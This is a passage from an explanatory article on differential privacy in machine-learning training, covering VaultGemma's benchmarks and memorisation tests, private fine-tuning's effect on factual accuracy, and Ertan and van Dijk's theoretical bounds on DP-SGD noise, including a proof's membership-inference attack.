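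On standard tests, VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy may explain only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe. The gap is especially wide on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts. It is narrower on a test of social common sense, where VaultGemma scored 46.2% and Gemma 3 49.3%.

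Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with small changes. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but they did detect some in every non-private Gemma model they tested. This test finds only exact or near copies of the text, so it couldn't detect subtler leaks, such as whether a particular sample was in the training data.

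Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists none among its recent posts up to October 2026. Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, which focused on helping companies fine-tune models on their own data.

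### Private fine-tuning and factual errors

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a lot of text, so it should need less from the private records. But a fine-tuned model can still fail to learn new facts, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. They asked the model to write each of these new articles and used another language model to check its claims against the original.

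| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, private fine-tuning removed most or all of the improvement, even though ε = 8 is a fairly weak guarantee, with μ of about 1.3 to 1.7 for common choices of δ. The differences are small, and the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy on the AI articles was not statistically significant. However, human checkers found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

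The guarantee requires some loss of knowledge, since a model with a small μ can't reliably reproduce a fact that appears in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it, and under stricter privacy the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequency they tested. The private models made up wrong details in place of these facts, possibly because they tended to spread probability over more possible next words.

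Common measures of quality can miss this problem. Private models often had lower perplexity than non-private ones, meaning they predicted real text better, yet the articles they generated contained more errors. A developer who uses perplexity to choose μ could therefore underestimate how many errors private training adds.

Private fine-tuning also needs extra memory, because the program has to measure each example's gradient before clipping it. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by estimating the gradient's length from random samples, and includes the estimation error in the privacy analysis. When Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on long texts this way, it performed as well as with exact clipping. Using less memory makes larger batches practical, but they lower the noise only up to the limit set by N times μ.

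### A lower limit on the noise

A developer with little computing power may prefer small batches and a small σ. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (January 2026), Ertan and van Dijk prove that this can't give strong privacy in the standard analysis. They consider one pass through shuffled data with M updates, where each record enters exactly one batch. At least one of two things must then be true:

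- σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or
- the attacker's advantage is at least ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With M = 10,000, either the noise multiplier is at least 0.23 or the attacker's advantage is at least 0.45. An advantage that large requires μ to be at least about 1.2.

The proof uses a simple attack:

1. At each update, the attacker subtracts the other records' known gradients and measures what remains in the direction of the disputed record's gradient, in units of the noise. If the record is absent, this gives M draws from N(0,1). If it is present, one of the draws, at an unknown position, comes from N(1/σ, 1) instead.
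2. The attacker declares "in" if the largest draw is above 1/σ.
3. When the record is present, its own draw exceeds 1/σ half the time, so the true positive rate is at least 50%.
4. When it is absent, a false positive requires one of the M noise draws to exceed 1/σ. If σ is below the limit, 1/σ is above √(2 ln M), and the chance of this is at most 1/√(4π ln M).

For M = 10,000 and σ = 0.233, the attack has a true positive rate of 54% and a false positive rate of 8.5%. Poisson sampling lowers the minimum advantage to about 0.29, because a record has about a 37% chance of missing every batch. This still rules out any μ below about 0.73.

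The limit on σ falls very slowly as M grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. Staying above the limit isn't enough for good privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the limit is 0.29, and a run with noise at that limit has an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass over the data and at least 219 after 25.

Ertan and van Dijk also measured how much this noise reduces accuracy. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier after 25 passes through shuffled data.

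| Batch size | σ | Noise-batch ratio | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.00064 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.00011 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

They conclude that even the minimum noise severely damages accuracy, but their runs exaggerate the damage because they kept optimiser settings chosen for training without noise. The accuracy loss also shrinks from 39 percentage points to 6 as batches grow, even though σ rises. With batches of 4,096, accuracy suffers mainly because the model gets too few updates to learn well even without noise.

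De and colleagues' run at μ = 1.57 had about the same noise-batch ratio and number of steps as the run with batches of 512. It reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9%, and had far better privacy because its noise multiplier was 9.4 rather than 0.33. It also used a different network, averaged each image's gradient over 32 altered copies, and had much larger batches. The theorem therefore rules out private training with very little noise, but it doesn't show that every private model must be inaccurate.

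### Enough noise to hide one record

In May 2026, van Dijk and Ertan published a positive result for random allocation, which puts each record in one randomly chosen batch per pass. They prove that with enough updates and enough noise, the trade-off function after one pass satisfies

f(α) ≥ 1 − α − γ

for a small gap γ. With σ = 1 and about 1.14 million updates, γ is at most 0.01, so an attacker's true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate by more than one percentage point.

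This doesn't contradict the January theorem, which also applies to random allocation. With 1.14 million updates, that theorem rules out strong privacy only for σ below 0.19, and the new one requires σ to be at least 0.46. Neither theorem covers the range in between. At σ = 0.19, the disputed record shifts one draw by about 5.3 standard deviations, roughly as far as the largest of 1.14 million noise draws. At σ = 1, it shifts that draw by only one standard deviation, so the attacker can't pick it out from the others.

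The example also calls for 11.4 million records, but the privacy bound doesn't require them. Van Dijk and Ertan chose this number to keep the noise in each average gradient at or below 0.1 times the clipping limit. The average batch has only ten records, and each update has about 40 times as much noise as in De and colleagues' run at μ = 0.25. Much of this noise could average out over a million small updates, but the calculation doesn't show how accurate the model would be.

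The bound is also loose, since numerical checks put the true gap for this example near 0.0005, about a twentieth of the proven 0.01. At very low false positive rates, however, a gap of 0.01 is a weak guarantee, because it would allow an attacker to identify 1% of members with no false positives, which GDP rules out for every μ.

The proven gap grows in proportion to the number of passes. To keep the total gap near 0.01, four passes would need 182 million records and 100 passes 114 billion. Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. In the Gaussian limit for very long runs, μ grows only with the square root of the number of passes, but van Dijk and Ertan don't yet have an error bound that would let a developer apply this result to a particular run.

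### Is the worst-case attacker to blame?

Ertan and van Dijk argue that their lower limit on σ comes from the attacker they assume and is "not inherent to DP-SGD as an algorithm". That attacker sees every noisy update, but someone who downloads a finished model sees only their sum.

Releasing only the final weights could make a large difference when batches are small. Suppose the loss is linear, training takes 10,000 updates with σ = 0.233, and a record enters one of them. An attacker who sees every update has an advantage of at least 0.45. If the attacker sees only the final weights, μ is 1/(0.233 × √10,000), or about 0.04, which limits the advantage to 0.02. A figure like this is only an estimate for ordinary neural networks.

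Changing this assumption helps much less with large batches, and even with a linear loss it would barely lower μ for the CIFAR-10 run with μ = 1.57. That run's noise multiplier is far above the lower limit, and the run loses accuracy because each image is hidden among only 50,000.

A developer could also assume that the attacker doesn't know the other records, or protect typical records instead of every possible one. Ertan and van Dijk suggest studying such definitions, which might allow less noise. The guarantee would then depend on what attackers actually know and how unusual a person's record is, and people with unusual records could lose the most protection.
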